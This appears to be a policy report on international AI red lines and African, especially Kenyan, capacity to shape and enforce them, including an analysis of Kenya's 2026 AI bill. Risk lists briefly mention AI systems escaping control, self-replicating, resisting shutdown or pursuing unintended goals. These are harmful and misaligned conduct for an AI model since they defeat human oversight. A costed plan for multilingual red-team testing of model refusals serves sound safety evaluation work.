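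How much a delay would hurt depends on what is holding a country back, a question central to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). Waiting six months for a better model does little harm where the main obstacle is electricity, but could lead to deaths where it is a shortage of doctors.

South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) recommends flexible rules suited to each developing country's needs. An absolute international ban removes that flexibility. This is a reasonable objection to a single worldwide rule on, say, credit scoring, but no African government needs the freedom to allow AI help with biological weapons. African governments could ask for guaranteed access to useful technology in return for accepting prohibitions that could slow its development. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar bargain,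 recognising that states that give up nuclear weapons have a right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

### Why frontier models matter to countries that don't build them

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make the fullest case for giving frontier models more attention. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would be especially dangerous in countries with weak institutions, frequent wars and economies built on cheap labour. They describe six risks:

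- **Lost income.** Companies that moved customer support and IT work to poorer countries could automate it at home, and robots could later do the same to manufacturing.
- **Deadlier wars.** Foreign powers already supply drones to armed groups in Africa and could supply more capable weapons.
- **Lasting authoritarian rule.** AI agents could watch dissidents indefinitely, and unlike soldiers, they would be unlikely to disobey an order out of conscience.
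- **Manipulation.** People in developing countries tend to trust technology more, and have had less schooling on average.
- **Cultural subordination.** Developers train models mostly on Western data and on human judgements that reflect particular cultures.
- **Mass death.** A system with goals its developers did not intend could kill very large numbers of people, or even everyone.

Some of these links are speculative. The evidence on schooling, for example, comes from studies of misinformation, not of manipulation by AI. The Global Call's six domains match only three of the risks: war, manipulation and loss of control. No red line would prevent the loss of call-centre jobs, because the model's buyer wants it to replace those workers. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions to put pressure on companies and Western governments,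 but their paper does not list prohibitions.

Their most useful argument for red lines is that a country can't keep a dangerous model out. If a government blocks an online model, people can still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from. Officials could try to slow the data centres that run the model, but they may not know which ones to target, and many will be abroad. A pathogen designed with AI would also cross borders. Only a limit on the developer protects people in Kenya from such dangers.

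This reasoning doesn't apply to a police camera network, because a government has to buy it, and national law can stop the purchase. It therefore makes sense to seek international limits on what a country can't keep out, and to use national or regional rules for what its institutions buy. Tombe and Kilungu similarly argue that global governance needs stronger regional and national rules alongside it.

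The United States and China have their own reasons to prevent AI-assisted pandemics, so an African delegation would add little by repeating that biological weapons are bad. It could add more by insisting that developers test safeguards in African languages and that the definition of a severe loss take account of a country's size, since richer countries have less reason to ask for either.

Iluobe and Selvan's argument about dependence is harder to turn into a case for red lines. They are right that infrastructure, standards and contracts are difficult to replace once a government has built its services around them. But limits on frontier models wouldn't necessarily reduce the power of the companies that build them. Licences and compulsory audits could even strengthen the largest developers, which can most easily afford them. Governments worried about concentrated power need other measures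 as well, such as competition law and contracts that let them change suppliers.

### An attack on a mobile-money system

Mobile money lets people keep a balance with their phone company, pay by phone and withdraw cash from local agents, often shopkeepers. A hypothetical attack on such a service shows how a model's abilities and a weak institution can together cause harm.

Suppose a software supplier publishes a fix for a flaw that lets outsiders move customers' money. Criminals can study the fix to find the flaw. A skilled gang needs six weeks to build a working attack, but a mobile-money operator installs the fix in four weeks, so its customers are safe. If an unskilled gang has a frontier model that can build the attack in one day, the operator is vulnerable for 27 days. A London bank that uses the same software installs the fix in three days and is vulnerable for only two.

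The same ability is much more dangerous to the slower institution. How much harm follows also depends on institutions. The gang sends the money through hundreds of accounts and collects cash from agents. Transfer limits would reduce the loss, as would a night shift with authority to halt payments. If the law makes the operator refund its customers, a market trader can buy stock the next morning, but otherwise she may lose her business.

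This danger is both a model risk and a deployment risk. Either a model that reliably refused to build the attack or an operator that installed fixes faster would protect customers, even if the other failed. Neither protection is complete, because criminals may find another model with weaker safeguards, and an operator can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Its examples include systems that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The word "uncontrolled" is important for Kenya because a mobile-money operator needs the same ability to find its own flaws first. An operator with few security specialists may benefit more than a large bank would. A complete ban would take that defence away. The Kenyan government should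 therefore want a rule that keeps such models from the public but gives trusted defenders access, including those in Africa.

Many mobile-money crimes don't require a frontier model. Segun and colleagues report that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as people's relatives and ask for money. They also report about 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last quarter of 2024, but that is a count of threats, not of successful attacks. The organisers would also prohibit AI tools that let novices steal login details on a large scale. But because criminals can already fake voices, a delay on large transfers to new recipients would probably protect more people than a limit on future models.

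### The six domains and African concerns

The origin of the frontier agenda helps explain what it leaves out. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister told the Global Dialogue that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. The Global Call has some African supporters, including Gbenga Sesan of the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, and the civil society group Gambia Participates. Each of the Call's six domains covers something that matters in Africa but leaves out related harms.

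| Domain | African concern it covers | Related concern it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Engineered epidemics where health workers are scarce | Wrong medical advice and translations |
| Loss of control | Dangerous systems that no border can keep out | Automated decisions without appeal |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Attacks on mobile money and public services | Slow repairs and missing refunds |
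| Lethal autonomous weapons | More destructive armed conflicts | Foreign supplies of ordinary drones |
| Mass manipulation | Election deepfakes and networks of fake accounts | Ranking algorithms that spread real users' hatred |
| Children's safety | Abuse material and manipulative chatbots | Trauma among moderators who review such material |

Surveillance, foreign dependence and job losses don't fit any of the domains. Of these, only surveillance could easily become a red line. Addressing dependence and job losses requires investment and economic policy. Most concerns in the table's last column need conditional rules.

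The experts in London discussed proposals closer to African concerns than those on the later list. These included a ban on political surveillance, a ban on AI that decides criminal sentences, and a right to challenge any AI-driven decision that materially affects a person's life, which would address Orembo's welfare example. Another of their domains, control of critical infrastructure, is missing from the later six. Their proposal for it would let an AI system recommend an action on a power grid or in a financial system, but not carry it out without a human.

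Adding such items might make agreement harder. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (2023) describes two reasons rich countries might prefer to talk among themselves: small, similar groups reach consensus faster, and only a few countries produce the most advanced AI. Both are plausible reasons to keep a treaty on frontier developers short, but they are less relevant to surveillance, because almost any government can buy the equipment.

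The number of items probably matters less than whether a new item restricts the governments that have to sign. Many governments could easily accept a ban on AI deciding prison sentences, since their judges already do that. A surveillance ban would be much harder to agree on, because it would restrict governments, including some in Africa, that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cameras. Participants in London also doubted that prohibitions based on human rights could reach far while many states are undemocratic and enforcement is weak.

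The Call's organisers have already compromised to build the broadest possible coalition, leaving the word "extinction" out of the text, as they explained in the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, has written that the exact wording of the red lines must come from a dedicated negotiation. African governments could therefore still ask for changes to the list.

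A separate agreement on surveillance would be more realistic than another clause in a treaty on frontier models. If China refused limits on police cameras, its refusal would not then block a ban on AI help with biological weapons. The London participants suggested writing red lines into procurement and financing arrangements. African governments, or the banks that lend to them, could start by refusing to fund camera networks that identify people at lawful protests.

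## How gaps in capacity keep countries out of decisions on red lines

A government that wants to change the list of red lines needs officials who can argue for the change and lawyers who can draft it. Later it needs inspectors who can tell whether a developer has complied. Most African governments are short of all these people. The shortage does less damage early on, when speaking up takes few resources, than later, when checking a frontier model takes skills and access that few governments anywhere have.

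### Who sets the agenda

Proposals for red lines usually start in open letters and small meetings, well before governments negotiate. Few Africans took part in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its website displays 65 of the more than 300 individual signatories, and three of those 65 work for African institutions: Gbenga Sesan, Rachel Adams and Adetola Salau, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister. At least five of the 90 or more signatory organisations are African: Paradigm Initiative, Tech Hive Advisory and CITAD from Nigeria, Gambia Participates, and the Africa Tech for Development Initiative.

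African names make up about 5 percent of each group, though the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people. None of the eight is Kenyan. These are minimum counts, since the names not on display may include more Africans.

The organisers held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They list representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, but none from an African government. They also mention contact with diplomats from over twenty countries, some of whom may have been African.

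The organisers' six risk domains are the ones that came up at every workshop, so a seventh workshop in Nairobi could have removed a domain but could not have added surveillance. An invitation gives participants much less influence if the organisers have already set the selection rule. African participants would also have had to change that rule, for example by asking the organisers to list any danger that came up in at least three cities.

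### Drafting and negotiation

Whoever drafts a red line decides much of what it will mean. The Call's cyberattack example depends on how fast defenders can repair software flaws. If the drafters assume repairs take three days, as they might at a London bank, a model that takes ten days to build an attack would be lawful, even though the attack would be ready before a mobile-money operator that needs four weeks had repaired the flaw. An African delegate could propose measuring speed against the slowest operators of essential services, but only if somebody in the delegation understands both the software and the treaty language.

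African experts have asked for red lines but have not drafted any. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, a research project based in South Africa, consulted specialists from several countries before making a submission to the Global Dialogue. They want clear red lines grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights. They also advise the Dialogue against "granular, prescriptive rules" and prefer flexible frameworks that each country can adapt. Their caution is understandable, given how often African states have had to adapt to rules written elsewhere, but a red line is itself a prescriptive rule and is easy to evade if it is vague.

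Most African states have had no part in negotiations on AI governance outside the United Nations. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) examines seven AI initiatives by organisations outside the UN system. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States are parties to all seven, while 118 countries are parties to none. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the African Group but none of the 29 states in the UN's Western group.

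Every African state has a seat at the UN, so the difficulty there is staffing. Negotiators often split into working groups that meet at the same time, and a country that sends one generalist can't follow them all. The Observatory's contributors ask the UN to pay for travel, hold sessions in African cities and report publicly whose input shaped the final decisions. Public reporting would cost the least and might be the most useful, because an attendance list doesn't show whom the drafters listened to.

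### Evidence, machines and specialists

Governments argue better when they have their own evidence. Segun and colleagues found that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 percent) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers counted a state as active if they found evidence of at least one government framework, government action or initiative by a group outside government.

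A government could meet that low standard without doing anything if a local non-profit was active. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three, and its government framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy. The figure is also old, since the data cover November 2021 to November 2023, before several of the continent's AI strategies existed.

The index's second edition covers the period up to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the 39 African countries surveyed averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 35 worldwide. Nigeria scored highest with 46, ahead of Egypt with 41 and Kenya with 40. Only 21 percent of the 170 African policy measures that the researchers documented are legally enforceable. The scores cover all of responsible AI, from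 workers' rights to the environment, so they don't directly update the 26.8 percent figure. But Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria have recently adopted new measures on safety.

Much of this evidence comes from the Global Center, a South African think tank with a team of 13, which compiles the index, runs the Observatory and employs Segun and several of his co-authors. It also raises money to close the gap it measures. However, the World Bank's figures also indicate a gap, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the index.

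Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to industry estimates that TechCabal cites, and less than 1 percent of its supercomputers, according to Segun and colleagues. Private companies and development banks, rather than governments, pay for most of the continent's new AI infrastructure. In April 2025, for example, the World Bank's investment arm committed $100 million to Raxio, which runs data centres from Ethiopia to Angola.

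No African state could match the supercomputers that developers use to train frontier models. The World Bank estimates that the hardware in the most expensive one, xAI's Colossus in the United States, had cost more than $7 billion by June 2025. But a body that only tests models needs far less hardware.

The shortage of specialists is harder to measure. Le360 reports that many African administrations lack people who can assess algorithmic systems or monitor whether their operators comply with the law. Richer countries have this problem too. The World Bank cites research by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which found that British regulators of health, finance and communications were short of AI knowledge and skills. African regulators therefore compete for the same few people against foreign governments and AI companies, which can pay more.

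### The work of testing one model

Suppose a regional team wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help in African languages, which an English test can't show. The team prepares 500 prompts in each of 25 languages. It runs every prompt five times, because a model may refuse four times and comply on the fifth.

500 prompts × 25 languages × 5 attempts = 62,500 answers

An AI judge grades all the answers, and native speakers check a random tenth, or 6,250. At two minutes each, this takes about 208 hours. Because the answers are in 25 languages, in practice the team needs about 25 people for about eight hours each, and twice as many if two people are to grade each of these answers independently.

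Preparing the prompts takes much longer. If a native speaker needs ten minutes to write or adapt each one, 12,500 prompts take about 2,080 hours, which is a year's work for one person. The team can reuse the prompts as long as it keeps them secret, so later models mostly require the 208 hours of checking. Checking ten models a year is another full-time job.

Checking a random tenth of the answers is enough to estimate how often the AI judge makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to enforce an absolute prohibition. If a model gave dangerous help once in every 1,000 answers and the AI judge always missed it, the 2,500 answers in each language would include two or three such cases. Reviewers who read 250 answers at random would have only about a 22 percent chance of finding any. They would do better to read every answer to the few prompts about the worst dangers.

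The computing for this test would cost only $625 if each of the 62,500 answers ran to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) and a million tokens cost $10. A university could run the test over the internet, even if its country had no data centre.

Testing AI agents costs far more than testing a chatbot's refusals. If each attempt at a long hacking or self-replication task uses $50 of computing, 500 tasks with five attempts each cost $125,000 for one model in one language. Segun and colleagues say limited computing makes it hard for African groups to evaluate frontier models. That is true for agents and for large open-weight models that the evaluators have to run themselves, but not for a simple test of what a chatbot will refuse.

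To find out what a model could do without its safeguards, evaluators need a version that lacks them, preferably before release. Ordinary customers can use only the released model with its safeguards on, and the developer may close the account of anyone who keeps asking for weapons instructions. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply the version evaluators need. It will probably require a confidentiality agreement and secure premises, and few African research groups have such premises.

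A testing team needs a biologist as well as Kiswahili speakers, because a speaker without that training can recognise a refusal but can't judge whether a method for making a pathogen would work. The team also needs engineers to build the test environment, a statistician, and security staff to protect the results, which would help criminals if they leaked. The need for these specialists is the main reason for several countries to share a team. The language work is easier to divide, since each language needs only about 83 hours of writing and 8 hours of checking per model.

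### What Kenya gets from the institutes network

Kenya is the only African member of the institutes network. Membership gives it a place in joint exercises, such as the one that tested models in Kiswahili, and a say in the network's testing guidance. The organisers of the Global Call suggest that the network could also help an international body verify compliance with red lines. If governments took up the idea, Kenyan officials would already have helped write the methods that inspectors use.

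When Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Kenya was the only member without a testing institute. It relied on its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, to represent it. An envoy can raise Kenyan concerns at a meeting, but can't run the thousands of prompts needed to test a model.

Kenya also does not gain computing power or a right to examine a company's unreleased models. The evaluators in the Kiswahili exercise used two open-weight models, so they did not need a developer's cooperation. The exercise shows that Kenyans can do useful testing, but not whether a company would let them test the models that most red-line proposals are about.

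Kenya also has no mandate to speak for the rest of the continent. Its work on Kiswahili helps Tanzania, but the results don't apply to Hausa or Amharic. Adding a second African member, perhaps Nigeria or Ethiopia, would improve language coverage more than enlarging the Kenyan delegation.

### After a breach

Enforcing a red line means detecting breaches, containing the damage and penalising whoever caused it. If a criminal used AI to attack a bank or a power company, the first public body to respond would often be a computer security incident response team, which helps organisations deal with hacking. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, citing the *World Development Report 2026* (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

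The ratio doesn't show how many countries lack a team, because a rich country may have separate teams for its banks, hospitals and ministries. Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, so their teams are not among the six. But other evidence confirms the gap in the poorest countries. World Bank experts estimate that only 20 percent of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. Even a team that can restore a hacked database may be unable to establish whether an AI model planned the attack.

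Regulators are also short of money. In a World Bank survey of data protection authorities, 43 percent of those in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were sufficient, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Almost any regulator would like a larger budget, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure.

Nigeria's experience shows that a capable regulator may not be enough to hold a large company to a country's rules. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws. Meta then said it might leave the country to reduce the risk of further enforcement. Nigeria has Africa's largest population, and a smaller country would have even less to bargain with. If ten African regulators brought the same case, however, a company would have to leave ten markets to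 escape it. The World Bank concludes that developing countries need to enforce rules across borders together.

### An African institute and its alternatives

Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

1. AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
2. An African AI safety institute.
3. Public education about AI, from schools to ministries.
4. An early warning system for AI-driven threats, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
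5. An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute and the language tests would do most to help African states check whether AI systems cross red lines. Under the plan, the institute would test models developed in Africa, study local risks and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum could help with enforcement, since its tasks would include bargaining collectively with technology companies.

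The plan doesn't include a budget or a host for the institute. Twelve staff at $60,000 each would cost $720,000 a year. Agent tests on eight models, at the $125,000 per model assumed above, would cost $1 million. With another $280,000 for language reviewers and premises, the total would be roughly $2 million, or about $36,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members. The actual cost could easily be several times higher, particularly if the institute needed secure facilities for biological tests.

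| Remedy | Host | Source of money | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI safety institute | None chosen | None named | Proposal |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | University of Cape Town and Global Center on AI Governance | Canadian and British governments | Launched; research and training under way |
| UN capacity-building network | Centres in five regions | UN support | 27 centres |
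| Global capacity-building fund | United Nations | None yet | Proposal |

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the closest thing to an institute so far. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), it has a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. Its staff are compiling a register of AI harms to women and girls, and they plan academic programmes and practical training. However, the hub is a research project, and no African government has authorised it to inspect AI models.

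Funding and corporate partnerships could also weaken the hub's independence. Britain coordinates the institutes network and is home to Google DeepMind, so a British grant might make African researchers hesitate to criticise either. Nothing suggests this has happened. The Global Center has also worked with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, and with Google on training for African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate both companies.

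Refusing all outside money would probably leave the hub with none. A better safeguard would be to cap each donor's share, publish the contracts and guarantee that researchers can release results without a funder's consent. An institute that tests models should take no money from the companies that build them. It would still need those companies to give it access to their models, and a company could withdraw access after a critical report. A law or treaty that required developers to provide access would remove this risk.

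Countries can share the testing before they have an institute. Kenyan and Tanzanian universities could prepare the Kiswahili prompts, Nigerian ones the Hausa and Yoruba, and Ethiopian ones the Amharic and Tigrinya, while a small central team negotiated access to the models and ran the tests. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI could provide some of the partners. Fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched it in February 2026, and it plans joint research and community-led assessments. One of its members is a laboratory of the technology company Cognizant, so the network too would need rules on conflicts of interest.

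Teams in different countries should not share tests of AI models' biological weapons risks as widely as other tests, because each extra copy of the prompts and answers could leak. For these risks, African governments may do better to place a few specialists in existing institutes abroad and insist on seeing the test results.

The UN's efforts are broader. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN's capacity-building network had 27 centres of excellence across five regions and that he had proposed a global fund, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). A UN fund would dilute any one donor's influence, but it would have to serve every developing region, and governments might well prefer to spend the money on data centres and training. African negotiators who want testers should ask for a reserved share of the fund.

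Outside funding has helped build lasting public bodies before. Between 2014 and 2023, the World Bank helped Ghana set up a national incident response team and a Cyber Security Authority, and people have used their cybercrime contact point more than 50,000 times (World Bank, 2025). Sierra Leone has also set up a national team (World Bank, *Trust by Design*, 2026). Ghana's experience is encouraging, but the work took nine years, and its team deals with a better understood problem than frontier AI.

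AI projects have often fared worse. The Observatory's contributors describe initiatives that start from nothing, grow, run out of money and collapse, leaving the next one to start from nothing again. They mostly prefer strengthening existing bodies, such as the African Union's development agency or Smart Africa, to creating new ones. That makes sense for hosting and finance, but neither body was set up to test AI models, and Smart Africa includes companies, so any testers based there would need their own budget and the right to publish their results.

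### Whether capacity is an excuse

A government that doesn't want limits on AI can blame a lack of capacity. Kenya has spent $219 million on facial recognition and vehicle tracking, enough to run an institute on $2 million a year for more than a century. The main continental texts on AI contain no prohibitions, though adding one would have cost nothing. These facts suggest that priorities matter at least as much as money.

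The second edition of the index gives some support to this view. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, African governments have implemented 66 percent of their policy frameworks on labour and skills, which is above the world average, but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. They can evidently carry out some policies with the civil servants they have. The researchers also documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya and Ghana have two of the four highest scores in Africa, so a better framework on paper doesn't stop a government from misusing AI.

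According to Le360, the index nevertheless attributes the differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than political ambition. Part of the contrast between skills and ethics fits this explanation. A ministry can announce a coding course and hire a university to teach it, often with a donor's money, whereas enforcing an ethics rule requires investigators, lawyers and years of litigation. But limited capacity can't explain why governments leave bans out of declarations, or why they fund cameras but not the people who would oversee them.

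How much a lack of capacity matters depends on whom the red line would bind. If it would bind the government, as a ban on political surveillance would, the main obstacle is lack of will, because a president can order the police to stop without any AI engineers. Capacity matters more for limits on what frontier models can do, because even a fully committed Kenyan government can't examine a secret model without specialists and the developer's permission.

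Donors could tell the two explanations apart fairly cheaply by paying for a shared testing team and asking each participating government to publish a list of the AI systems its police and welfare agencies use. Only 18 percent of the 135 countries in the index require such disclosure. Compiling the list takes a few officials and no computing power, so a government that took the money for testing but refused to publish the list could hardly blame a lack of capacity.

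## Kenya's attempts to put AI prohibitions into law

The AI bill before Kenya's parliament in 2026 did not name any kind of system to be banned. It would have let a minister decide that later, and in October a Senate committee recommended dropping the bill. Parliament could have banned certain government uses of AI that year without hiring anyone to test models, since such a ban needs little technical capacity. Kenyans who want a court to stop an AI system still have to rely on the Constitution and data protection law.

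### The law that already applies to AI

Kenya's 2010 Constitution does not mention AI, but it protects privacy, equality, free expression and fair administrative action, and people can enforce these rights in the High Court. Parliament can limit most of them, but Article 24 requires the state to show that a limit has a clear basis in law and is justifiable in an open and democratic society. Article 25 lists four rights that no law may limit: freedom from torture and cruel treatment, freedom from slavery and servitude, the right to a fair trial, and the right of a detainee to come before a judge (habeas corpus).

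These four rights are the closest thing Kenya has to red lines, and they apply whatever technology an official uses. The police could try to justify a facial recognition search under Article 24, but they could not justify secretly holding the person the software identified.

In April 2026, Justice Chigiti of the High Court barred a litigant, on fair-trial grounds, from filing any more machine-generated pleadings until a law allows them, according to Radio Generation's *Court rules undisclosed AI drafting of pleadings violates fair trial*. The order binds only that litigant. The judge also held that it is "next to impossible" to tell which parts of a pleading a machine wrote, which would make a general ban on such pleadings very hard to enforce.

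The Data Protection Act of 2019 is more specific, but its right against solely automated decisions has exceptions for contracts, decisions that another law authorises and people who have consented. The Act also exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, and the police could cite that exemption for a camera network. The Act's duty to assess risks in advance has proved more useful in court and was central to the Worldcoin ruling.

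Kenya has no dedicated AI regulator, but its data protection commissioner oversees systems that use personal data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* is therefore too broad in stating that the country has no regulatory oversight of AI. During Immaculate Kassait's six years as commissioner, her office handled over 13,000 complaints, issued 459 determinations and took 206 enforcement actions, according to Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*. That is about one determination for every 28 complaints, though the office may have settled others informally.

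In November 2026, Justice Francis Andayi doubted whether the commissioner has the power to award compensation. He also thought it would be unfair for the same official to investigate, prosecute and decide a case. His ruling leaves earlier awards in place, but it gives companies a new argument against the regulator that Kenyans currently depend on.

### The strategy and the first bill

The government launched its National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* describes it as a plan for ethical, inclusive and innovation-driven adoption. The strategy can guide ministries but cannot create offences. It covers risk fairly seriously by African standards, but it acknowledged that Kenya had no dedicated AI law and that regulation was expected to come gradually, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal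 framework* (2026).

In an earlier attempt at legislation, the Robotics Society of Kenya asked parliament in 2023 for a law requiring people and companies working in robotics and AI to register. The proposal had little to do with prohibitions. *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026) compares it to the way Kenya regulates engineers and accountants. Technology experts objected that registration would stifle innovation, and the bill went no further after a National Assembly committee reviewed it in early 2024.

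### What the 2026 bill contains

Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. The Senate published it on 19 February and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to its *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The law firm Oraro reproduces the clauses with comments in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. Clause 25 sorts AI systems into four tiers, loosely modelled on the EU's AI Act.

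| Tier | Test in the bill | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | "Severe threats" | Prohibited, but regulations may allow exceptions |
| High risk | Use in a critical sector, such as health, education, finance, security or employment | Assessments, records, public registration and annual reports |
| Limited risk | "Moderate risks" | Disclosure |
| Minimal risk | "Negligible risks" | Disclosure |

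The bill does not define "severe threats" or give an example. It would create an AI commissioner to classify systems and recommend categories to the minister, the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, who would set them in regulations. The law could therefore come into force without banning anything, and a later minister could remove a ban without a vote in parliament.

Even a system in the top tier would not necessarily face an absolute ban. Clause 25 prohibits such systems outright, but clause 35 makes it an offence to deploy or operate one "except in circumstances prescribed by regulations". The minister could put mass surveillance in the top tier and then exempt the police. The bill therefore contains no red lines, only a procedure for making prohibitions that might not be absolute.

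The commissioner would have the power to enter premises and inspect systems after reasonable notice, demand documents, summon witnesses, issue orders and impose fines. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the president would nominate one for parliament to approve. The president could remove the commissioner for incompetence, among other grounds, on the minister's recommendation and after the Public Service Commission had investigated.

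This is reasonable protection for a new regulator, but the minister would still control the list of banned systems. The office would also investigate complaints, impose fines and set up the appeals mechanism for its own decisions. A company could challenge that arrangement using Justice Andayi's reasoning about the data protection commissioner.

Most of the detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Before deployment, the provider (usually the developer) or the deployer would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights. They would also have to keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years, and be able to explain the system's decisions. If a system generates someone's image or voice, they would need that person's explicit consent and would have to label the result. The commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems, including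 those that county governments use.

The bottom tiers are more regulated than their names suggest. The duty to disclose a system's purpose, its limitations and the measures taken against bias applies to every AI system, so the supplier of a spam filter could commit an offence by failing to disclose this information.

The maximum penalty for most offences is five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The maximum is one million shillings or six months in prison for disclosure failures, obstruction, and breaches of the commissioner's ethical guidelines that cause harm. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. Fines of this size could ruin a Nairobi start-up but would have little effect on a large foreign company. Nigeria's 2025 fine against Meta was more than 5,000 times the higher maximum.

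The drafting is careless in important places. Clause 35 creates the offences, but its penalties refer to offences under section 34, which is about public bodies and creates none. Another clause requires the "user" of a system to give people a human review of automated decisions, yet the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Read literally, this means a borrower whom the software turned down would also have to provide the review. Senators could fix both mistakes with short amendments, but a defence lawyer would exploit them if they didn't.

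### A police camera network under the bill

Suppose the police want to install cameras in Kisumu with software that compares faces in a crowd with the national identity register. Under the bill, the classification would go roughly as follows:

1. The definition of AI includes computer vision, so the bill covers the software.
2. The police are the deployer, and the company that sells the software under its own name is the provider. Public bodies have to comply with the law, so the police get no general exemption.
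3. Security is one of the listed critical sectors, which makes the network high-risk. To move it into the top tier, the commissioner would have to conclude that it poses severe threats, and the minister would have to adopt a category that includes it.
4. As a high-risk deployer, the police would assess the risks and the effects on human rights before switching the network on. The commissioner would review both assessments and enter the network in the public register. The bill does not require the commissioner's approval before launch.
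5. If the police skipped the assessments, those responsible could face up to two years in prison. The maximum would be the same if the network were in the banned tier and the minister had made no exception.

The assessments and the register would improve on current practice, but an unfavorable assessment would not stop the police from going ahead. The commissioner could order them to stop, but that would mean confronting the government, whose minister can recommend the commissioner's removal.

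Even the assessment requirement might not apply to Kenya's existing police cameras. The bill makes it an offence to deploy a high-risk system without an assessment, but it has no transitional clause for systems already in use. A court might count each new use as a deployment, but parliament could remove the doubt by giving operators a year to assess their existing systems.

### The proposed red lines the bill leaves out

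The bill does not prohibit any of the Global Call's ten examples by name, though a few of its clauses address similar concerns.

| Proposed red line | Nearest provision in the bill |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | High-risk duties for systems in security and public administration |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Duty to disclose the nature of a system and how far it is automated |
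| Child abuse material and manipulation of minors | Consent rule for images and voices, with no specific rule for children |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Duty to let a qualified person override critical decisions |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down | The same override duty |
| Nuclear launch decisions, superhuman persuasion, cyberattack agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication | None |

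The override duty is weaker than it looks because the minister would decide which decisions count as critical, and the list of offences doesn't clearly include a breach by a private company. The bill also sets no capability threshold and requires no safety evaluation for frontier models. A model that could copy itself to other machines would be in a tier only if the commissioner assigned it to one.

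HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* lists social scoring by governments and subliminal manipulation among the systems the bill prohibits, and describes a separate AI Authority. None of these appears in the clauses that Oraro reproduces. The two prohibitions resemble ones in the EU's AI Act. A campaigner who relied on the summary would wrongly believe that Kenya's senators had proposed a ban on social scoring.

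Such bans would not be hard to add. The senators could list three or four forbidden practices in clause 25 itself, delete the minister's power to make exceptions to them, and leave everything else to the regulations. The first forbidden practice could be identifying people at lawful protests, which would settle the Kisumu case at the third step.

### The case for the bill

*Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026) reports that Nyamu wants to fill gaps in the Data Protection Act and the Science, Technology and Innovation Act by creating an office to oversee AI risks. The Senate's digest also mentions lost jobs, the originality of academic and creative work, and children's use of AI. iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* emphasises the further benefits of a penalty for fabricated videos of political opponents before an election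 and human review of automated decisions about loans, jobs, welfare and insurance.

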